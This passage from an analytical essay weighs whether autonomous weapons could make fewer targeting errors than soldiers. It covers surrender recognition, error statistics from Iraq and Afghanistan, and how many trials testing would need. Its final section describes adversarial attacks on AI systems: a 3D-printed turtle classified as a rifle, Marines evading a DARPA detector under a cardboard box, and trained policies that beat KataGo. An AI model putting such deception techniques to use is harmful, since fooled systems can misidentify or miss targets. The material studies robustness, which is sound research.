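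Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. Heller holds that only the visible sign counts, and cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, who says that existing weapons can recognise raised hands.

Heller's argument is more convincing for a soldier who stands in the open with his hands up. But the protocol also protects a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, and recognizing this can take more interpretation. An unconscious soldier lying apart from his comrades may look to a computer like one waiting in ambush. A crippled warship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat may have the same radar profile as one that is ready to fire. Sparrow, who gives both examples, considers having fighters carry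 a "surrender beacon", but an unconscious soldier cannot switch one on. Bo notes that many states accept that it is still difficult to train machines to recognize people who are wounded or surrendering.

People also fail to recognise surrender, as the anxious police officers who shot at surrendering suspects showed. Sparrow thinks a weapon that cannot recognise surrender could still be ethical if its targets had only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either. But a loitering munition that circles for hours gives people plenty of time to surrender, so it needs to recognise when they do.

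So far the disagreement is about performance, and tests could settle much of it. Dignity raises a further issue. The law allows an army to kill an enemy soldier in his sleep, and a machine that recognised every surrender perfectly would still kill him, while a person might let him live. Some critics want a human involved in every killing for this reason. Heller answers that sparing lawful targets can make war less humane, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and fear. He may be right about the overall effect, but that does not answer critics who value the freedom to show mercy whatever its overall effect.

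### Two boys with toy guns

Human Rights Watch's example of a frightened mother running after two boys with toy guns is more difficult for Heller. Whether the boys may lawfully be attacked depends largely on whether the guns are real. The ICRC accepts that even a child can lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but pointing a toy at a soldier does not count. Heller thinks a machine could spot obvious toys, and cites PatScan, a commercial threat detector that can reportedly recognise certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty.

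Schwarz and Renic point out that this figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. It provides very little evidence about whether a machine could tell a toy from a rifle in a war zone.

Heller conceded the point for the harder version of the case, in which the guns look real and the mother says nothing clear, and he repeated in 2025 that some such cases need human judgement. This is consistent with his account of the law, since he says only that IHL has a machine logic most of the time. But an army could not rely on that logic in a street where children play.

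How much the example helps the critics depends on their argument. If they expect machines to shoot more children than soldiers would, researchers could test this by staging similar scenes and counting each side's mistakes. A machine might do better than Heller's exhausted recruit without understanding the scene. Since a robot does not need to protect itself, an army could program it never to fire at anyone who has not fired first. It would spare the boys but also fail to fire at many armed enemies.

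Such a rule would involve some human judgement, because the people who wrote it would have accepted missed targets to protect civilians. That might satisfy a critic who wants people to make the law's difficult choices, but not Heyns if the machine could still kill those who did fire, because no person would make a new decision about each of them.

### Who would change their minds?

Heller sorts his critics by whether they would accept autonomous weapons that complied with IHL better than soldiers do. Several have said they would not. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says one could oppose even a "technologically perfect Killer Robot". The lawyer Robin Geiss suggests that the irrationality of a human decision to kill may be part of what gives it moral substance. In a 2018 report, Daniele Amoroso and others argue that no foreseeable technical improvement could override the argument from dignity.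 Amoroso also helped develop the objection about deceptive inputs, so a machine that nobody could fool would address only one of his concerns.

Heller places Sparrow among those who would change their minds, but Sparrow's 2016 paper does not support this. In it, he says that a lower civilian death toll would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for the weapons, but he criticises the moral framework behind that case and calls for a ban anyway. He also rejects waiting to see how the weapons perform, because he objects to their use rather than their effects.

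| Critic | Main objection | Would fewer civilian deaths change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Heyns | A person must decide on each use of force | No |
| Leveringhaus, Geiss, and Amoroso's 2018 report | Killing requires a human decision | No |
| Sparrow | Killing by robot disrespects the enemy | No, though he grants that it would be a strong argument |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Possibly, if the reduction were large |
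| Bo | The law requires judgement, and the data for a comparison are poor | Unclear |
| Schwarz and Renic | Machines cannot grasp what killing means, and the technology is unreliable | It would answer only their doubts about the technology |

Heller finds Schwarz and Renic ambivalent. They call a side-by-side comparison unproductive, but they also insist on comparing people with autonomous weapons as they actually perform. These positions are compatible, since someone can think both that the comparison misses the moral point and that Heller has the facts wrong. But readers need to know which objection they are dealing with, because better computer vision could answer only the factual one.

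Heller also objects that his critics' positions, unlike his own, cannot be falsified. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts that machines will always perform worse than soldiers but will not say what evidence would count against that prediction. It does not apply to moral principles, because they are not predictions. Heller relies on a moral principle himself, that what matters in choosing how to fight is reducing civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering. If machines kept failing, he would give up his forecast but would have no reason to give up that principle.

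## What is known about how often soldiers and machines err

Heller's test depends on how often soldiers and machines err, although no figures would answer the objection from dignity. The "humans also err" argument rests on the factual premises that soldiers commit wrongful attacks at some rate and that machines can have a lower one. Checking either premise requires the number of wrongful attacks and the number of chances to commit one, which are encounters with people or objects that nobody may lawfully attack. Investigators have learned a good deal about the wrongful attacks of American troops, but hardly anyone has counted the encounters in which troops correctly held their fire.

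### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's case relies on a survey by the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), a group of US Army specialists who studied troops in Iraq. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006 and also drew on focus groups and interviews with commanders, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The programme had begun in 2003, but this was the first time it included questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

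Besides the tenth of the troops who admitted mistreating non-combatants or their property, Arkin lists answers about attitudes and reporting:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
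| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen per cent of the troops also thought that all non-combatants should count as insurgents, and just under 10 per cent said that their unit changed the rules of engagement to complete the mission. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) adds that a later survey by the same office, published in 2008, had similar results.

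The sample was large enough that, if it was random, the true share of troops who would admit mistreatment was probably within about one and a half percentage points of the reported 10 per cent. But this figure counts people rather than encounters, so a marine who kicked one civilian during a whole tour counts the same as one who did it every day. None of the published questions covered how often troops had shot a civilian by mistake, so the survey does not measure the error that a better sensor might prevent.

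The answers about reporting are more useful here because they suggest that military records are incomplete. If more than half of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed an innocent person, a military that counts wrongful killings from its own reports will probably miss some.

Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing non-combatants. These figures count witnesses as well as killers, so they don't show how many atrocities there were. If 30 men watched one murder, all 30 would be counted.

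### Mistaken identity in Afghanistan and Iraq

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, reviewed civilian deaths in Afghanistan for the US military. CNA's report on autonomous weapons (CNA, 2018) drew on this work, including Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*. The report attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops deliberately fired at civilians they mistook for fighters. Misidentification was as common a cause as being near a lawful target, which many people assume is the usual reason civilians die.

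The report describes three cases:

- In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a place from which fighters had attacked them before. The post had come under attack every day of the previous week, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four others. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles.
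- In February 2010, after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, American snipers saw a man climb out of a ditch with what looked like a weapon and shot him dead. Afghan police who were with the snipers realised that he was a local farmer.
- Later that month, in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy for about three and a half hours. Helicopters then attacked it, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching the drone's video had told the crew that there were children, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground who had to decide.

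The first two cases match the description of soldiers under threat who have little time to think. In the third, the drone's crew were in no danger and had hours to watch, but vital information was lost as it passed from one group of people to another. A machine's lack of fear would not have solved that problem, though software that sent the analysts' warning straight to the ground commander might have.

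Heller points to misidentification figures from Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that people are bad at telling a pickup from a tank. CNA's figure of one half is the share of civilian casualties due to misidentification, not the share of decisions that were wrong, so it cannot establish how bad they are. If the army had prevented all other civilian casualties, the figure would have risen to 100 per cent even if soldiers had made no more mistakes.

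In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent. That share was high partly because the Iraqi army inflicted few casualties. If the enemy and accidents had caused 1,000 casualties instead of 90, the same 19 would have been less than 2 per cent of the total.

The share of civilian casualties caused by misidentification does help to estimate how many better identification could prevent. If nothing else changed, a machine that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. *Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts errors in American counterterrorism strikes into five types. Besides misidentification, they are failing to detect civilians, setting off secondary explosions, hitting civilians who enter the area after the weapon is launched, and misjudging proportionality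 before the strike. Better sensors might reduce some of these other errors, but a low rate of misidentification would not show that they had.

CNA's account also shows that an army can reduce its errors without replacing its soldiers. After an incident at Bala Baluk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, by the American estimate, General Stanley McChrystal changed how international forces in Afghanistan planned operations. Commanders positioned snipers beforehand so troops would need artillery and bombs less. Intelligence staff studied normal daily life in an area so troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Civilian casualties caused by these forces fell over time, with no apparent harm to their missions or their own safety.

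This weakens Heller's case that human error is almost impossible to correct. The research he cites concerns training individuals to think without bias, which rarely works in combat. The army in Afghanistan instead reduced the number of decisions that soldiers had to make in the heat of the moment. But the fall in casualties does not by itself show how far the error rate fell, because casualties also depend on the amount and type of fighting.

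### The *Vincennes* and the Kabul drone strike

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to a study Heller cites, crew members considered more than once that the aircraft might be civilian, but the captain held to his first belief that it was hostile. Arkin calls this "scenario fulfilment" and Heller calls it "confirmation bias". Heller also cites research concluding that the crew neglected correct information from their computer system because they trusted the machine too little.

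A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and had not seen children who were outside the frame of the drone's video. An Air Force general who investigated the strike also cited confirmation bias. The operators discounted contrary signs, including the presence of an American nutrition charity.

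These incidents differ in what a machine could have done about them. The sensors on the *Vincennes* correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. Software that gave the sensor data enough weight might have held fire. In Kabul, the video did not show the children, so a machine using the same video would not have detected them either.

Neither case gives an error rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that American warships in the Gulf had tracked 10,000 airliners and shot down only this one. The disaster would be just as terrible, but their rate of wrongful attacks on airliners would be 1 in 10,000, and a machine would need an excellent record to do better. Even then, the underlying risk would be uncertain, because one error in 10,000 encounters is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

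### Marksmanship and laboratory tests

Heller also uses figures on how well soldiers shoot. To qualify as an expert, an American infantry soldier must hit 36 of 40 targets. A sharpshooter needs 30 and a marksman 23. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, which approximated combat by making weapons jam and requiring soldiers to reload, 7 per cent shot at expert level, 31 per cent at sharpshooter level and 37 per cent at marksman level, while 25 per cent did not qualify. A study of New York police found that officers who returned fire between 1998 and 2006 hit the shooter only 18 per cent of the time. Other research found that anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent.

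Bo doubts that accuracy rates are a useful benchmark. Heller replies that protecting civilians requires soldiers to hit the fighters they aim at without hitting bystanders. Marksmanship does matter for this reason, particularly in a crowded street, but missing a paper target is different from attacking a civilian. A soldier who misses in an empty valley may harm nobody, but one who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots accurately will kill him. The Army's results show that a machine might aim better than many soldiers, but they don't show that it would choose better targets.

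Soldiers also miss targets by not firing. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's US Army interviews with 400 men who fought in the Second World War, which found that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at the 15 per cent figure. Even if it is right, it has no direct bearing on wrongful attacks.

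Shoot/don't-shoot experiments, such as those on racial stereotypes and anxiety, come closer to measuring how often people err, because the researchers know the correct decision in each trial and can divide the number of wrongful shots by the number of chances to make one. In the anxiety experiment, police officers shot nearly 20 per cent of the suspects who were trying to surrender when the officers were anxious, almost double the rate when they were calm.

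Other experiments tested the effects of mental fatigue. In one, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding task became 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Heller puts the increase at 33 per cent in a second study, in which the task required soldiers to repeatedly stop themselves from responding, much as they must when deciding not to shoot. Nearly all the soldiers in that study had qualified as experts or sharpshooters, so good aim did not protect them from this kind of error. Active-duty infantry on a realistic course also shot at more people, friend or foe, when under high stress.

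A relative increase means little without the rate it started from. If rested soldiers wrongly shoot 1 harmless person in 100, a 16 per cent increase raises the rate to 1.16 in 100, whereas a starting rate of 30 in 100 would rise to almost 35. The experiments also differ from combat in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Participants do not risk death, which should make them calmer than soldiers in combat. But they also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they may have less time than a patrol would to look, ask for advice or take cover. A laboratory error rate of 20 per cent therefore cannot be taken as the rate at which soldiers in war shoot people who are surrendering.

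### Counting the decisions that went right

Bo objects that statistics on human errors in targeting are missing. Heller answers partly with laboratory experiments, and complains that Bo gives no reason to doubt them. The experiments support his claim that fear, fatigue and stereotypes make people shoot when they should not, which we can accept without knowing the exact rate in war. But Bo is right that comparing humans with machines requires statistics. To say that a machine errs less often than a platoon at a checkpoint, someone has to know how many cars the platoon stopped, how many were harmless and how many harmless ones it fired at. Laboratory results cannot supply these figures, because they come from different people facing different choices.

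Even the number of civilian deaths is uncertain. The American-led coalition against Islamic State estimated that it had accidentally killed 1,139 civilians in about four years of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Lewis discussed the accuracy of that figure in PBS NewsHour's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*. According to Lawfare, official and independent reviews have all criticised how the Pentagon investigates and reports civilian casualties.

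For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Unlike most official counts, theirs included site visits even where no one had already complained. Their figure includes strikes on lawful targets that killed civilians, so it is not a rate of wrongful attacks. But if official records can be wrong by a factor of 30, an army could introduce a machine that makes many more errors than its soldiers and still report an improvement.

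Secrecy adds to the difficulty, as Bo notes, and so does disagreement about what to count. She asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds that states do not agree on how much error to tolerate. She also cites medical research in which people tolerated fewer errors from AI than from humans. That may explain public reactions to a machine's mistakes, but it does not show whether the lower tolerance is justified.

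CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or objects by mistake. It suggests that using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution under the law of war if they have the lower rate. This is close to Heller's view, but the comparison requires data that armies have mostly not gathered. RAND points to a possible model in the US Air Force, which investigates accidents to learn from them, not to punish anyone, and quickly uses the results to prepare for new missions. Troops might report more of their mistakes to such investigators, though victims may feel that the system lets culprits escape punishment.

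### Hitting a target and choosing one

The most impressive public figures on machines come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of attack drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Pilots often lose the radio link near the end of a drone's flight, because of jamming or because the drone is too low, but software that follows the target through the drone's camera does not need the link.

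This is a large military advantage, but the hit rate measures how often a drone hits its target, not whether the target was lawful. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and locks the drone onto it, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the ambulance. A drone that chose its own targets could have the same hit rate and be far better or far worse than the pilot at telling the two vehicles apart.

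Heller names Ukraine as a country that uses autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, and quotes a newspaper report of a drone that followed a man by itself after locking onto him. The quoted passage does not describe how the drone came to select him. In his earlier article, Heller mentions two drones that can attack without a person's intervention, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher. He acknowledges that a person normally supervises their missions, so their record in the war mostly reflects people and machines working together.

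On image recognition, Heller cites Malong Technologies, a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about the same as people. That task is hard, and software has improved since. But catalogue photographs show whole objects in good light, whereas a drone's camera may capture only half a vehicle under a tree. Distinguishing a fighter from a civilian in the same jacket is also a different task from distinguishing a jacket from a coat.

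When fighters are rare, a machine with a 5 per cent error rate can also mark far more civilians than fighters as targets. Suppose a machine correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians, and 1,000 people walk down a street, 10 of whom are fighters. The machine would mark 9 or 10 of the fighters as targets, along with about 50 civilians, so about five out of six people it marked would be civilians. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers with the same error rates, which is one reason an army should not let soldiers or machines fire on appearance alone where fighters are rare.

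Few published statistics compare soldiers and machines on the same military task. Bloomberg reported one such comparison in 2024. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, the Pentagon's target-recognition software. In snow, the software's figure fell below 30 per cent, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. Computer vision has advanced quickly since then, so the result does not show the limit of what machines can do now. The figures also cover only how often soldiers and software recognised tanks. The army would also need to know how often each mistook other vehicles for tanks, because a system could find every tank by labelling every vehicle a tank.

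Machines have killed people by malfunction as well as by misidentification. Lin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous South African cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Critics who use such cases against machines face the same problem as defenders who use the *Vincennes* against people. An accident shows that an error is possible, but estimating how often to expect one also requires knowing how many times similar weapons worked properly.

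Public evidence therefore supports a limited version of the second premise. Machines can outperform people at guiding a weapon to a target, and in some settings they can match people at recognising objects. The evidence does not yet show that autonomous weapons choose lawful targets in populated areas more reliably than soldiers do. An army may have better results, but it cannot persuade outsiders with them while they remain secret.

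### How many faultless trials?

If an army tests a machine on people and objects it must not attack, and the machine makes no mistakes, its true error rate may still be above zero, because the test may have been too short to reveal a rare error. Statisticians can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95 per cent confidence rules out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

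(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a machine completes a large number of trials, n, without an error, the army can be confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 faultless trials, that means fewer than about 1 error in 100 encounters. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

How much testing a machine needs therefore depends on the human rate it has to beat, which is the figure that nobody has.

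| Wrongful-attack rate to beat | Where the rate comes from | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Anxious police officers in the experiment | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | Invented | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Invented | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | The invented record of warships in the Gulf | 29,956 |

If soldiers erred as often as the anxious police officers, an army could show in an afternoon of testing that a machine was better. If soldiers wrongly attack only one in 10,000 harmless people or objects, the army would need almost 30,000 trials without an error. Without the human statistics that Bo complains are missing, no one can say when a machine has been tested enough.

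A good machine may also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Testers can allow some errors if they run more trials. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 4,700 trials if they allowed one error, or about 7,800 if they allowed three.

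These numbers apply only if every trial could reveal a wrongful attack and the trials are independent. An encounter with an enemy tank doesn't test for wrongful attacks, because the tank is a lawful target. If half of the encounters in a test involve lawful targets, the army needs 6,000 encounters to get 3,000 useful ones. Flying a drone past the same 30 farmhouses 100 times produces 3,000 results, but these may amount to little more than 30 independent trials. If the software misidentifies one farmhouse, it may do so on every pass, and the test leaves out other farmhouses that the software might misidentify.

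Each setting also needs its own evidence. By Heller's standard, 3,000 faultless trials in the desert would not justify using the machine in a village. Software updates also require new evidence, because an update that fixes one error may introduce another. Testers could reuse some of the old evidence if they knew the update affected only a small part of the system, but this is hard to establish for a neural network.

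Heller is right that, with simulation, a machine can be tested in far more situations than a soldier can rehearse. But a million simulated encounters show only how the machine performs in the simulation. If its designers never thought of a farmer carrying a sickle across her back, the trials will not show how the machine would respond to one, however many are run.

### Why driverless cars are easier to judge

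In 2018, CNA cited an early study in which self-driving cars were five times more likely to crash than ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. The self-driving cars obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. CNA concluded that designing autonomous weapons to follow the law would be necessary but not enough to prevent accidental deaths.

Later results were very different. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of the underlying data.

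Defenders of autonomous weapons would like to have this kind of evidence, which shows that machines can do better than people at a dangerous task in public. A critic who had treated the first crash figures as a permanent limit on driverless cars would have been wrong, and critics of autonomous weapons could make the same mistake about early failures.

The comparison was possible because driving is well documented. Waymo knows how far its vehicles have driven, and governments estimate how far people drive. Companies must report crashes to regulators, and police reports provide figures for human drivers. People who are hurt can call the police or a lawyer. Researchers adjust for crashes that human drivers never report and for differences between cities, and other experts can dispute those adjustments.

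Even with all these records, rare events are hard to measure. American driving results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that they had a lower rate. Waymo could reach a conclusion about injuries with far fewer miles because injuries are much more common than deaths.

Drivers' error rates can be measured in crashes per mile, but war has no equivalent unit. An army may know how many missiles it fired, but it rarely records every person whom a soldier considered shooting and left alone. Mistakes can also be hard to detect. A car crash is usually obvious, but a strike on the wrong house may look like a success from the air. The witnesses may be dead or living in territory that investigators cannot enter, and the army that made the mistake often controls the evidence. Conditions also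 change much more in war than on a familiar road, partly because enemies try to cause mistakes and other drivers usually don't.

Armies could still borrow a method from engineers who test cars. They could install target-recognition software on drones that people fly, without connecting it to the weapon, and record what it would have attacked. The soldiers and the software would then face the same people and vehicles. Investigators would have to find out who or what was actually there in a random sample of all these encounters, including those in which nobody fired, or they would miss correct decisions not to fire. Near-misses would also be useful because they are more common than deaths. For example, a soldier might prepare to shoot at a farmer and then notice that he is carrying a sickle.

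Such a trial would be expensive, and an army might not want to publish what it revealed about its own soldiers. But it would provide error rates for humans and machines in the same war, which Heller's test requires. The army would learn much less about how easily the software can be deceived, because an enemy has little reason to trick software that cannot fire.

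## What experiments show about deceiving machines and people

Researchers have tested deception in the laboratory for more than a decade, mostly with photographs and games. Their results help to show whether an opponent can reverse the ranking of soldiers and machines, and whether Amoroso and colleagues are right that a person would never make the mistakes that altered images cause in a machine.

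### Altered pictures and objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most are slightly altered pictures or objects, such as the picture of a school bus that a network took for an ostrich. Zhou and Firestone (2019), psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, describe another kind, patterns that look like nonsense to people but that a network recognises as a familiar object. A weapon that relies on such a network could therefore mistake a meaningless pattern for a target.

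Some researchers doubted at first that images altered to fool a classifier were a danger outside a computer, because the effect tended to vanish when the image was photographed from a new angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) removed much of that doubt with a 3D-printed turtle. With the turtle's surface altered, an image classifier labelled it a rifle from every viewpoint tested. With the surface unaltered, the classifier recognised the turtle nearly 100 per cent of the time.

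The researchers had picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's labels, so they could apparently have chosen a different mistake. Being able to choose the mistake would matter to an enemy who wants to provoke an attack rather than hide his own vehicles. But the classifier that the turtle fooled was made for everyday photographs and had not been trained to resist deception.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

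Fooling a machine does not always take expert knowledge. Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The story concerns a system that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had developed to detect people. The system was part of a programme called Squad X, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

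A DARPA team spent six days improving a robot's detection system with a group of Marines, Business Insider reported. Eight Marines then put the robot in a traffic circle and tried to reach and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The Marines easily evaded the sensor, according to WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023).

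HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* notes that the story comes from one person, whom the book calls "Phil". The story describes a game at the end of a training course rather than a controlled trial, and no human sentry faced the same tricks. Still, a sentry would very probably have noticed a box with people giggling inside it.

The Marines made the machine miss people who were there, but they did not make it mistake a civilian for a fighter. The story is therefore better evidence that an enemy can hide from a machine than that he can cause a massacre by deceiving one. Engineers could add somersaulting people to the training data, and software for detecting people has improved a great deal since. But six days of data on how Marines normally move did not prepare the system for people who had a reason to move differently, and engineers could not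 easily have listed beforehand everything that eight inventive Marines might try.

### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

The cleanest evidence on deception comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. It plays better the more it searches, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human.

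Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacking program played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's internal workings.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computers. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule to prevent these early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the repaired version.

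A second trained attacker found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, often until one move before it loses the ring.

This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When the researchers gave KataGo 10 million search steps per move, which would take more than an hour a move on high-end home hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

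Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, which plays Go badly and defeats KataGo only because it has learned to exploit one flaw in KataGo's play. The players therefore can't be ranked by who beats whom, since KataGo beats the best professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo.

People could also use the trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

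Two details of these experiments are worrying for autonomous weapons. KataGo was most confident in the positions where it was most wrong, so allowing a weapon to fire only when its software is confident would not prevent such an error. Go players had also used KataGo since 2019 without anyone exploiting the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues knew. Thousands of trials against ordinary opponents would not have revealed it, because ordinary opponents do not play in the way that exposes it.

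### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began to repair the flaw in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, for about half as long as its first training, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a variant of the same trick.

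In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer, posting as lightvector, explained that a newer network had improved mostly in positions shortly before the capture. A careful opponent could still set the trap earlier. Another poster mentioned a mid-level amateur who had reported using the trick successfully.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developer's own training against the trick, which by then had more than doubled. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the flaw came from the type. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

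| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages do not form a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search. Every attacker in the table used a version of the same encirclement, and people can easily defend against all the versions. The researchers also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally take one back. An attacker using this trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was running with less search but still enough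 to play at a superhuman level.

The defences did help when KataGo searched more before each move. After the arms race, a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Finding new attacks during the arms race also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. An army that discovered how an enemy was fooling its weapons might therefore be able to stop that particular trick quickly, as supporters of the weapons hope, but it could not be sure of stopping the next one.

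Tseng and colleagues wanted a Go program that could not be led into game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, a standard that resembles Heller's relational test. None of the defended programs met it. Go should have been an easy case, since the program was already much better than people and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two events in Go during the summer of 2026 show that a program can be much stronger in ordinary play than against tricks. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. He started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game he avoided fights and secured territory, which is ordinary good play. By contrast, the researcher who used the trick had given KataGo a nine-stone advantage, although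 he was playing an older version.

In August the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing senselessly. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His remark is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that the flaw remains.

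Researchers have found similar weaknesses in programs that play other games. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes programs that play competitive Pokémon battles. The best one won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But other programs, trained to exploit the four strongest of these, eventually beat them about 100 per cent of the time. Strong human players also learned to beat the best program after playing it enough times in a row.

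*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods for a two-player game, including some that pit a program against a varied group of opponents. Wang and colleagues had suggested such methods as a possible remedy. Programs trained this way were harder to exploit than programs trained with single-player methods. But each finished program still eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained against it.

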